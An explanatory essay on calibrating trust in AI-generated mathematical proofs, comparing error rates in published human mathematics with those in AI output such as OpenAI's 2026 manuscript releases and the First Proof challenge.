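# Trust in AI-generated mathematics: whether it needs the same skepticism as papers and textbooks, and how to calibrate it

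## What is being trusted, and how it can be wrong

AI-generated mathematics consists of the proofs, calculations and examples that artificial intelligence systems produce, mostly systems built on large language models. They now produce it faster than people can check it. Anyone who wants to cite such a result, write software that depends on it or build further research on it has to decide how far to rely on it, often before any specialist has read it. Some people defend relying on AI-generated results by pointing out that published mathematics contains mistakes too. Whether that defence works depends on what a reader gets from a mathematical result (a claim together with its proof or computation) and how the result can be wrong.

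### Proof in principle and in practice

In principle, a proof is a chain of statements that starts from axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics, and ends at the claim. Each statement follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. In *Formal Proof*, Hales (2008) uses the term "formal proof" only for an argument whose every inference is traced back to the axioms, with no appeal to intuition. Hardly anyone writes mathematics like this by hand. Hales cites a calculation that writing out the number 1 takes over four trillion symbols in the system of Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from set theory.

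Journals print proofs as arguments in ordinary language and symbols, leaving out whatever the author expects a trained reader to supply. Saunders Mac Lane, quoted in Hamami (2019), *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, called such an argument a sketch with enough detail for a "routine translation" into a formal proof. The sketch can leave out a great deal. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, compared two versions of the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement in combinatorics. The paper version has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, while the version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, has at least 910 separately stated pieces.

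A gap is a step that a proof needs but does not contain. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, observed from interviews with mathematicians about their refereeing that many gaps are deliberate. Referees do not usually fill in every gap. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, draws on the same line of interviews to describe how a referee typically compares the outline of a proof with what is already familiar and checks line by line only the parts that look surprising or suspicious. So in practice a proof is an argument that persuades experts, and the fact that it persuades them is good but not conclusive evidence that a formal proof exists.

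Philosophers use the term "Standard View" for the idea that an ordinary proof is good because it corresponds to a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) criticize this view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for what mathematicians value in a proof, since some wrong proofs have taught the field a lot and a correct one may teach it nothing. They may well be right about value, but correctness is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem. They also grant that arguments that satisfy mathematicians can generally be made formal.

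A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof written as computer code against fixed logical rules. The check covers only the statement as coded, so a person still has to confirm that it matches what the mathematician meant.

### How a language model writes a proof

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. As Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the program then draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes a proof this way from the first word to the last, as it would any other text. Training has made the probabilities good enough for models to settle open conjectures, but no step in drawing tokens checks whether a line follows from the one before it.

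An agent is a model together with the software around it, called a harness. The harness runs the programs and literature searches specified in the model's output, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. In Rethlas, one of the systems Liu describes, one agent drafts a proof as a series of lemmas (intermediate statements) and another referees it. The referee receives the draft and the references, but not the reasoning that led to them. It reports any errors and gaps, and the first agent revises the draft until a report lists none.

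This can make a large difference. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro by itself gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, had a correct one in 44 minutes. Even that proof had a flawed citation. The theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, and the agent instead cited a survey that omits the part of the theorem the proof uses. An agent's proof has already passed some checking, but the reader may not know how strict that checking was. Out of many drafts, the agent keeps one that its own referee passes, so that draft is either correct or wrong in a way the referee misses.

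### Proofs, computations and examples

An AI system's answer may be a proof, a computation, or an explicit example, and each needs different checks.

Examples are the easiest claims to check. Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. In 1903 Cole refuted this with two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, a case quoted in the essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, without knowing how Cole found them. The same goes for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude in July 2026. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map is reversible if a certain determinant, computed from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a specific map in three variables. To check it, one confirms that the determinant is a nonzero constant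 and that the map sends two different points to the same place. According to Liu, a check in Isabelle followed within a day.

The number or table that a computation produces doesn't show whether the calculation contained a mistake. To check it, someone has to redo the calculation, preferably by a different method, or at least have the code. Mathematicians faced this problem with the four-colour theorem (four colours suffice for any flat map), whose proof relies on a computer to check a huge number of cases. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) describe how authors won acceptance for such proofs by publishing code that others could rerun, confining the computing to separate, clearly stated lemmas, and adding data for sanity checks.

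A proof of a general statement is the hardest of these to check, because every step has to hold and successful test cases can't make up for a failed step. Answers often combine more than one of these. For example, someone who claims to have found the densest packing of some shape offers a specific packing, whose density one can measure, and a proof that nothing denser exists, which measurement can't confirm.

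### A true theorem with a wrong proof

Here is a proof that the product of any four consecutive positive whole numbers is a multiple of 24. Any four consecutive numbers include a multiple of 2, a multiple of 3 and a multiple of 4. Their product is therefore a multiple of 2 × 3 × 4, which is 24.

The claim is true, but the proof is wrong. The argument doesn't rule out the multiple of 2 and the multiple of 4 being the same number, and a multiple of 2, 3 and 4 need not be a multiple of 24, as 12 shows. Trying cases won't expose the mistake, because every product is divisible by 24: 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 is 24, 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 is 120, 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 is 360, and so on. A computer-checked proof of the theorem wouldn't make this argument valid either. DeDeo and Duede make this point with what they consider a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. The repair takes a line or two. Four consecutive numbers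 include two even ones, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8. One of the four is also a multiple of 3, and since 8 and 3 have no common factor, 24 divides the product.

That was a repairable error, meaning a false step or missing argument that someone can fix without changing the claim. The citation of the wrong source in the Rethlas proof was another. A fatal error leaves the stated claim unproved, and fixing it takes a new idea or a changed claim. D'Alessandro makes nearly the same distinction, calling a proof fixable if experts can correct its mistakes without significant new mathematics (though in that paper "fatal" covers any error that makes the argument incorrect as it stands). Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, which other mathematicians fixed using Perelman's own methods. A claim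 may still be true even if its proof has a fatal error. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before someone found a fatal error in it, but the theorem was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of a computer in 1976.

The two are not always easy to tell apart, and experts have reclassified some proofs. For some time mathematicians saw hopeless flaws in Camille Jordan's proof that a closed curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside, but many now consider those flaws modest.

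A reader who needs only the claim can often be more confident in it than in the proof. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* concludes that wrong proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims, though it acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal. The anecdotes are also about human mathematicians, who mostly try to prove things they already have reason to believe. It would be rash to assume the same of an AI system given thousands of problems with the instruction "prove or disprove".

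### What a reviewer can report

How bad an error is and how much a reviewer has established are separate matters. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, went through 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They distinguish four findings, which in plain words are these:

- Confirmed error: the reviewer has established a false statement, an invalid inference or a violated hypothesis, or has a counterexample that others can reproduce.
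- Unresolved gap: a necessary step lacks the justification that an independent reader would need to verify it.
- Omitted but recoverable step: a derivation is missing or compressed, and a reader can supply it without changing the claim. One of the OpenAI manuscripts called an optimization "direct" and did not show the steps.
- Incomplete checking: the reviewer did not go deep enough to judge the step either way.

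People most often overlook the last of these, because "no error found" can describe both incomplete checking and full verification. No confirmed substantive error in a main result remains in the 18 assessments. But for the eighth result, an inequality about volumes, one reviewer asked for minor revision and another for major revision, saying that several analytic passages were too compressed to verify. Neither had a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki declined to call the result refuted or fully verified, or to average the two opinions.

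A reported error can itself be a mistake. In an early audit of the sixth result, Sienicki and Sienicki objected that a condition in a lemma was reversed. But the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. They withdrew the objection, which was correct only for the altered formula. Because they were the auditors, their summary of the reviews is not an outsider's view.

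### Trust as a probability

Since neither a proof's appearance nor a reviewer's silence settles the matter, it helps to treat trust as a number: the probability that a result is correct, given what one knows about it. "Correct" needs a stated bar, for instance "contains no fatal error". Evidence then moves the number by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the result is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

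odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the result is correct than if it is wrong. Suppose half of comparable results are correct, so the odds start at 1:1. If a new result passes a check that correct results pass three times as often as wrong ones, the odds triple to 3:1, or a probability of 75%. The starting odds matter as much as the check. If only one comparable result in ten is correct, the same pass raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%.

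Evidence that appears equally often with correct and wrong results has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's confidence in a result. Good writing from AI systems is close to this because, as Liu warns, they write just as fluently when they are wrong. Good writing from human authors used to be some evidence that their mathematics was correct. Klowden and Tao describe the "smell" by which experienced mathematicians judge an argument before checking it, and note that people without good mathematical intuition tend to leave visible flaws in their arguments.

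Two rates describe how good a check is. Its catch rate is the share of wrong proofs that it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. They fix the likelihood ratio for each outcome:

ratio for a pass = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − catch rate)

ratio for a rejection = false-alarm rate / catch rate

Suppose a check catches 70% of wrong proofs and mistakenly rejects 10% of correct ones. Given 100 correct and 100 wrong proofs, it passes 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones, a ratio of 3 to 1, so 75% of the proofs that pass are correct. It rejects the other 80, of which 10 are correct, so a rejected proof still has a 12.5% chance of being correct.

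Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, point out that such a reviewer can also score high on accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare. They instead measure how many passed candidates an expert must read for each valid one. For the check above, that number is 1.33 when half the candidates are valid and 4 when a tenth are.

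The plain names are useful because technical terms conflict across papers. Nie and colleagues use "false negative" for the rejection of a valid solution, while *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses it for the acceptance of an invalid proof. In a small test in that study, the AI checker rejected all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones, a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. One false alarm arose because the checker read a definition literally, which allowed zeros, while the human expert had tacitly assumed there were none. Some would call that a real gap in the proof. Nie and colleagues similarly note that an error that is harmless in a proof sketch may be serious in production, so a catch rate is meaningful only with a statement of which errors count.

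By late 2026 these have become everyday questions. In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than a century old, found with Claude and written in Lean. A month earlier OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts at once, and according to Liu about half of them were unverified at the time. Expert reviewers cannot keep up with that much output, and people will want to use some of these results long before anyone has refereed them.

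## The baseline: how often published mathematics is wrong

Published mathematics contains mistakes, but nobody knows how many. Medicine and psychology have large literatures on how often their findings are wrong, while mathematics has only a few small counts, a much-repeated remark by an editor and, since 2025, some screenings by AI systems. These sources count different things, so their percentages mean little until the reader knows what each one measures.

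An error rate based on published corrections would miss most errors. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, cite Joseph Grcar's finding that mathematicians publish far fewer corrections than researchers in other fields, and doubt this is because mathematicians make fewer mistakes. Some journals privately tell authors to post corrections on their own websites. Theodore Hill, who had counterexamples to claims in a 2006 paper, was still trying to publish them in full more than two years later.

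Refereeing lets errors through partly because many referees don't check every line. Frans and Kosolosky describe a survey that asked 27 journal editors whether a referee should check all the proofs in detail, some of them or none. Of the eleven who answered, five chose "all" and six chose "some", though one of the five added that checking some would be acceptable.

### Bergman's reviews

The best-known figure, one third, comes from reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews papers after publication. Bergman read the papers more carefully than most of its reviewers. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport judged that 17 of the 51 reviews Bergman had written by the early 1990s reported an error. Lamport's *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022) also gives the count for all 84 reviews Bergman eventually wrote,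 of which 28, again a third, report an error. Lamport defines an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. He meant to count only serious errors, so he left out typos and easily corrected mistakes.

In a few talks, Lamport had said that this third of papers had incorrect theorems. He retracted that in *Errors in Proofs* (2019), explaining that the third includes papers with either an incorrect proof or an incorrect theorem. Incorrect results appeared in 8 of the first 51 reviews (16%) and in 11 of all 84 (13%).

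These samples are small, and they weren't drawn at random, since all the papers were in Bergman's area, ring theory. If they had been a random draw from a larger literature, 17 errors in 51 papers would fit a true rate of about 22% to 47% (a 95% interval). With all 84 papers, the range narrows to 24% to 44%, and for incorrect results the range is 7% to 22%. These intervals account only for chance in sampling, not for possible differences between ring theory and other fields. Lamport sees no reason to expect a large difference, but has no data on it.

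The count also depends on some judgment calls. Two of the "error-free" papers only corrected errors from Bergman's earlier reviews, and without them the first batch becomes 17 of 49, or 35%. Lamport classified the first batch twice, about 25 years apart, and takes comfort in getting 17 both times, but the second time he counted a borderline review as no error so that the totals would match.

A false result is always a fatal error, so at least 13% of these papers contained a fatal error, though not necessarily in the main theorem. The share could be as high as a third if none of the other flawed proofs could be repaired, and higher still if Bergman missed any.

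### The remark about half of all proofs

Some sources give a higher figure, that about half of published proofs are wrong, and usually attribute it to an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*. A reader's comment on Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?* traces it to a 1990 article by Michael de Villiers, which took it from a 1983 book by Gila Hanna. In that version, an unnamed past editor said that about half of the proofs "were incomplete and/or contained errors", although the theorems were "essentially true". Richard Hamming, in a 1998 article quoted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, named the editor as Ralph Boas and described the proofs as "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Frans and Kosolosky credit the claim to Davis's *Fidelity in Mathematical Discourse* (1972) and say only that half of published proofs contain errors.

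These may well be retellings of one person's impression. The difference in wording matters, because "incomplete" is a much weaker criticism than "plain wrong". Andersen's interviews showed that authors leave many gaps on purpose, and a specialist can fill them. None of the versions includes a count, a list of papers or a definition of an error. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* sees an unusual number of reviews, so the remark has some value, but it is still a guess, and other guesses are far lower. One mathematician, quoted second-hand in the same essay, thought that about 1% of papers had serious flaws. In both the Hanna and Hamming versions, most of the theorems were true.

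### Screening the literature with AI

AI systems can read far more papers than Bergman could. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, describes a system, built with the help of GPT-5 and Claude, that went through tens of thousands of papers on arXiv, the repository where mathematicians post their work, often before any referee has seen it. The system works out its own proof of a paper's claims, compares the two and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct", "paper incomplete" or "both wrong". The error rates by field depend on whether one reads the abstract on the arXiv listing page or the paper itself:

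| Field | Listing page | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| History and overview | not given | 13.6% of 403 |
| Dynamical systems | not given | 11.4% of 20,666 |
| Numerical analysis | 9.6% of 23,761 | 9.6% of 23,761 |
| Category theory | 0% of 93 | 6.1% of 3,720 |
| Geometric topology | 6.5% of 13,209 | 3.6% of 446 |

The total of "over 37,000" papers fits the three fields in the abstract on the listing page for Rivin's paper. The fields in the paper itself add up to 48,996, but its conclusion gives a total of over 65,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Rivin still puts category theory at 0% and tries to explain why. The figures probably come from different stages of a run that was still in progress, but a reader can't tell which are final.

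A bigger problem is that these are rates of flagged papers. Rivin discusses several flags in detail but doesn't say how many a person checked. The examples are not reassuring. The system flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and in four of them the verdict was "both wrong", meaning that its own attempt had also failed. For one of the four, Rivin prints a counterexample to Euler, a series with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which has a simple closed formula. According to the explanation, it has this formula even though the gaps between exponents are unbounded, but the gaps actually alternate between 1 and 2. The series may still refute what Euler wrote, but anyone who checked the explanation would have noticed the mistake.

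To get from flags to errors, one needs to know how many flags are real and how many flawed papers the system misses:

share of papers with an error = share flagged × share of flags that are real / catch rate

The true rate for dynamical systems could be lower or higher than 11.4%. If half of the flags are real and the system catches 90% of flawed papers, the true rate is 6.3%. If 80% of the flags are real and it catches only 60%, the true rate is 15.2%. Rivin's figures give no reason to prefer either estimate. The severity of the errors is also uncertain. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, notes that models reviewing mathematics papers tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos.

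A study of papers about AI does include a human check. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 54% of the flags concerned mathematics, a category that runs from typos in equations to invalid proofs. One flawed proof was meant to show that a method of summarizing graphs never gives two different graphs the same summary. It assumed that if the pooled values of two graphs match, their individual nodes match too, but pooling discards which value came from which node.

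The authors checked 316 of the study's roughly 11,650 flags themselves (less than 3%) and confirmed 263, or 83%. That rate may not hold for the other flags, because all 316 came from 60 papers in which the checker had reported something potentially substantive. The authors also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them (67% of the mathematical ones). If both rates hold across the study, about 3.9 of the 4.66 flags per paper are real mistakes, and the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes.

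Most of these mistakes are minor. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of papers at one conference, 31% at the other and 36% at the journal. "Substantive" here covers anything that could confuse a typical reader, such as a paper overstating the size of its dataset by a factor of 100. Human reviewers and the checker also disagreed about severity. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the humans marked 86, with 62 marked by both. These percentages therefore don't measure how often theorems are false or proofs are wrong, and they come from a field in which proofs are often a small part of a paper.

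*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports a much smaller test that is closer to ordinary mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician in Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 48, that is 10% to 21% of the papers, not counting any mistakes the AI missed.

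One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in which the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes certain kernels. A co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier, and the theorem still seems to hold with the description corrected. In some of the other papers, the AI found true counterexamples to stated theorems. Someone who knows the area can often check a specific objection like this in minutes, so it is odd that the large screenings included so few human checks.

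### Textbooks

There seems to be no count of textbook errors even as good as Lamport's. Errata lists don't provide one, because they mix misprints with wrong proofs and contain only what readers have reported, so a long list may just mean that a book has careful readers. Still, having many readers should help catch errors, and sometimes it does. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Robert Carmichael published a proof of a conjecture in number theory in a 1914 textbook and realized it was wrong only after two readers questioned it.

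Readers can also miss problems for decades. In 2026, Axiom Math's formal verification system flagged a gap in Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which economists have taught ever since. According to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Aumann had stated an assumption without proving it. "Broken" may be too strong a word, because when Scott Kominers, who has taught the theorem dozens of times, asked colleagues about the gap, they thought it made sense and that Aumann knew about it.

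Brent (2021), in *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors*, recalls an error that nearly got into a famous textbook. In 1976 Brent published an analysis of an algorithm for finding greatest common divisors, and one of its formulas lacked a term. Brent had tested the formula on a computer, but the machine worked to only about eight decimal places, too few to reveal a missing term smaller than 10^−11. Nobody noticed for 21 years, although other papers cited the analysis. Then Donald Knuth, while revising *The Art of Computer Programming*, used the analysis to calculate a constant and got a value that differed from Brent's at the fourteenth decimal place. Brent's value was correct because it came from a calculation that didn't use the faulty formula. They resolved the discrepancy just in time for the new edition.

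AI has made it practical to translate a whole textbook into Lean, which ought to be the most thorough check of all. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe how some 30,000 AI agents formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) cites a project called ATLAS that has produced more than 45,000 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) from 26 textbooks. These projects have mainly aimed to scale up formalization and test AI systems. Their numbers measure how much the agents wrote, so we can't use them to work out how often the books were wrong.

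Even a project that set out to count errors would have trouble, because when an agent can't prove a theorem from a book, the book may be wrong, or the agent may have mistranslated it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out a condition because it came at the end of a long definition. This made a later theorem impossible to prove, and the agent couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Counting failed theorems would have wrongly added this one to the book's errors. If an agent adds a missing hypothesis without recording it, on the other hand, the book's mistake isn't counted. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which covers the formalization of research literature, sensibly lists defects in the source separately from incorrect translations.

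*FormaTheoria* deals with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over a very large literature. That literature is also the subject of the largest batch of errors in *Proof errors*, a list kept by the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein. Bernstein records that in October 2026 Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims about the classification. These don't necessarily affect the classification itself, and we can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many claims Axiom Math examined.

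### How an error spreads

Mathematicians build on published theorems, usually without rechecking them. One professor whom Frans and Kosolosky quote said of a proof's correctness, "If it is in a journal, I assume it is." Brent gives an example of what can follow. In 2016 Vassilev-Missana published, in a refereed journal, the identity

(1 − P(s))² = 2/ζ(s) − 1 + P(2s)

for whole numbers s greater than 1. Here ζ(s) is the Riemann zeta function, the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n, and P(s) is the same sum over prime numbers only. Léo Agélas then borrowed the argument, extended the identity to a wider class of functions and used it at the heart of a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Agélas sent the preprint to Brent in 2021.

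The identity is false. Brent rearranged it so that 2/ζ(s) stood alone on one side and tried s = 2. That side came to 1.2159 and the other to 1.2230. Either author could have run this test with a short program. Agélas's proof relies on the identity, so it fails too, as does a second theorem in Vassilev-Missana's paper. Similarly, among the papers Bergman reviewed, two of the first eight with incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers in the same set.

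These errors are less worrying if the ones in important theorems come to light quickly. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, argues that people who build on a paper will inevitably find any significant error in the parts they care about, so an error that survives for decades must be in something nobody cared about. He is probably right about the general tendency, but some errors in widely used results have lasted for decades. Bernstein's list includes a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961, which many people knew and used before Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002. It also includes a flawed argument from 1970 that later papers reused, and that other mathematicians showed in 2018 could not be repaired.

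### Flawed proofs and false theorems

Most of the evidence suggests that theorems with flawed proofs are usually true. In Bergman's reviews, 17 of the 28 papers with errors had no incorrect result. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes a story from Gian-Carlo Rota about David Hilbert's collected papers. The originals were full of errors, some of them serious, and Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them. She was able to correct all but one paper, a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis, without major changes to the theorems.

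Aaronson's own mistakes fit the same pattern. The post describes three flawed proofs whose main results all survived. One proof lacked a step that a standard argument supplies. The other two had fatal errors, and getting around them took new ideas from other researchers. Aaronson also estimates that out of about 80 papers accepted at a leading conference in theoretical computer science, authors typically have to withdraw at most one completely. That is at most about 1%, but the estimate is from memory and leaves out errors that nobody has found or that spoil only part of a paper.

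So flawed proofs are common, and false main theorems are rarer, perhaps much rarer. I would be wary of anything more precise.

Nobody has taken a random sample of papers from across mathematics, had specialists read every proof, and graded the errors on a scale fixed in advance. The existing counts are per paper, and a paper usually contains several theorems, so the chance that any particular theorem is wrong should be lower. Bergman's reviews are still the best source of a starting figure for refereed papers. In those reviews, about one in three papers had a serious error and about one in eight had a false result, but both figures come from one careful reader in one small area of algebra.

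## The starting estimate: how often AI mathematics is wrong

The figures for AI-generated mathematics are newer than those for the published literature and vary much more. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew 3 of the 722 manuscripts it had just released (0.4%). That same month, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra failed to satisfy expert referees on three out of ten research problems. Both figures can be accurate, because the first is a share of released manuscripts and the second is a share of research problems.

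### Three rates from one system

Suppose someone gives an AI system 100 problems. On 40 of them it reports that it has no solution. It presents answers to the other 60, and half of those are wrong. The company running the system then checks the 60 answers, throws out 27 of the 30 wrong ones (and, by mistake, 3 of the correct ones) and releases the remaining 30. Anyone describing this system could now quote any of three rates:

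- Failures per attempt: 70 of the 100 problems did not yield a correct answer, or 70%.
- Errors per claimed answer: 30 of the 60 answers were wrong, or 50%.
- Errors per released result: 3 of the 30 released answers were wrong, or 10%.

Benchmark scores usually reflect the first rate. Someone who asks a model for a proof and gets one needs the second, and someone reading a company's release needs the third. The third can be low even for a mediocre model if the company checks strictly, but it doesn't apply to answers that haven't been through the same check. Here the check has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1.

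### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families, each about one problem (Xie, *What the Machine Invented*, 2026). OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. All 372 families together cover 9% of the problems posed.

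Outsiders don't know what happened with the other 3,600 or so problems, so they can't conclude that the model's answers are wrong 91% of the time. The model may have given up on most of them, or it may have produced thousands of wrong proofs that OpenAI's checks caught. Both possibilities are compatible with the release, but they imply very different error rates per claimed answer.

The withdrawals came less than 24 hours later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. It also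 quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI withdraws papers it can't repair. So the three withdrawals look like fatal errors, while the revisions are a mixture. The outdated citation hardly matters and the repaired proofs had fixable errors, but a corrected statement may have hidden a fatal error, since the claim changed.

Three manuscripts in 722 is 0.4%, and seventeen is 2.4%. The first figure is only a lower bound on the rate of fatal errors, because it includes only errors found by the second day. Hardly anyone could have read much by then. One manuscript, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, runs to 199 pages. If careful readers had read 5% of the manuscripts (36 of them), three withdrawals would be 8% of what they had read. If they had read 1%, it would be about 40%. Even Xie's survey, also from October, covers only 38 of the 372 families, and it is meant to extract new ideas from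 the proofs, not to certify them. Published corrections also understate the errors in human papers, because they include only the errors someone has found.

The count also depends on whether one counts errors or the manuscripts they affect. A single sign error invalidated three manuscripts because two of them relied on the first. Other manuscripts in the release are linked in the same way. For example, a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. If each of these three manuscripts had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct would be 73%.

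Outside work can also raise confidence in a result. The 199-page manuscript contains a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and four other papers in the release cite it. The claim would also follow from the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge released a Lean proof of that hypothesis in November.

About 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean certificate, according to Leech and colleagues. OpenAI warned in its release notes that some of the results without one may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Readers should therefore start by assuming that a result without a complete certificate is less likely to be correct than the average result in the release.

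### Closer readings of OpenAI's results

Nie and colleagues found a much higher error rate in eleven OpenAI preprints, each with a claimed solution to a central problem in its area. An AI system they had built for checking proofs found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions still held after the proofs were revised.

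Liu, one of Nie's co-authors, cites the October release as the source of the eleven manuscripts, whose topics include Kakeya sets in four dimensions and distances between points in the plane. OpenAI had changed or withdrawn 17 of the 722 manuscripts within days, but all eleven that were checked closely needed correcting. If 76% of such manuscripts had a nontrivial mistake, eleven out of eleven would happen only about one time in twenty, so the true share is probably higher. This assumes the eleven are typical, and they may not be, because papers on central problems are likely to be longer and harder than the rest. Nie and colleagues were also demonstrating their own tool, though the experts' confirmation makes this less of a worry.

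So the mistakes were repairable as far as the main conclusions go, which is also the usual pattern in human papers.

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August have a cleaner record, and they were produced with more help. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with the model's assistance, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the announcement omitted how many other problems OpenAI had tried without success.

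In the 18 assessments that Sienicki and Sienicki examined, no confirmed error remains in any of the ten main results, though the eighth was not fully checked. The fourth, sixth and ninth results have only one assessment each, and some favourable reviewers accepted parts of the analysis without rederiving them.

Other mathematicians have since supported some of the claims using other methods. The seventh result is about finding the point of a lattice (a regular grid in n dimensions) closest to a given point. OpenAI's theorem is that even an approximate answer, within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best distance, is hard to compute. Song later proved hardness for factors up to nearly n^(1/8). If the two theorems use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's implies OpenAI's, so a flaw in OpenAI's proof would no longer make the claim doubtful.

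The fourth result, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture in operator algebras, has only partial support. Zhou found a separate counterexample with AI assistance, so the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof is wrong. But Zhou's counterexample is a single pair of groups, while OpenAI claimed an infinite family.

Ten results without a fatal error is a small sample. If 26% of such results were fatally flawed, a set of ten would still have no fatal errors about one time in twenty. OpenAI also chose these ten and supplied certificates for all of them, so their record isn't a reliable estimate of how often its unformalized manuscripts are right.

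### First Proof

AI companies choose which results to release, so measuring the error rate per attempt requires someone else to choose the problems in advance. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, does this with problems they have solved but not yet published.

In the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas from their own research and gave everyone a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models had solved two of them in the team's earlier tests. Five proofs from an internal OpenAI model appeared to be correct, as did six from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, although experts disagreed about one of the six.

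The five and the six are less comparable than they look. OpenAI acknowledges in *first proof submissions* that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. It also first considered its answer to the second problem likely correct, then changed its mind after outside criticism. So one of the roughly six answers it had thought likely correct was wrong. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

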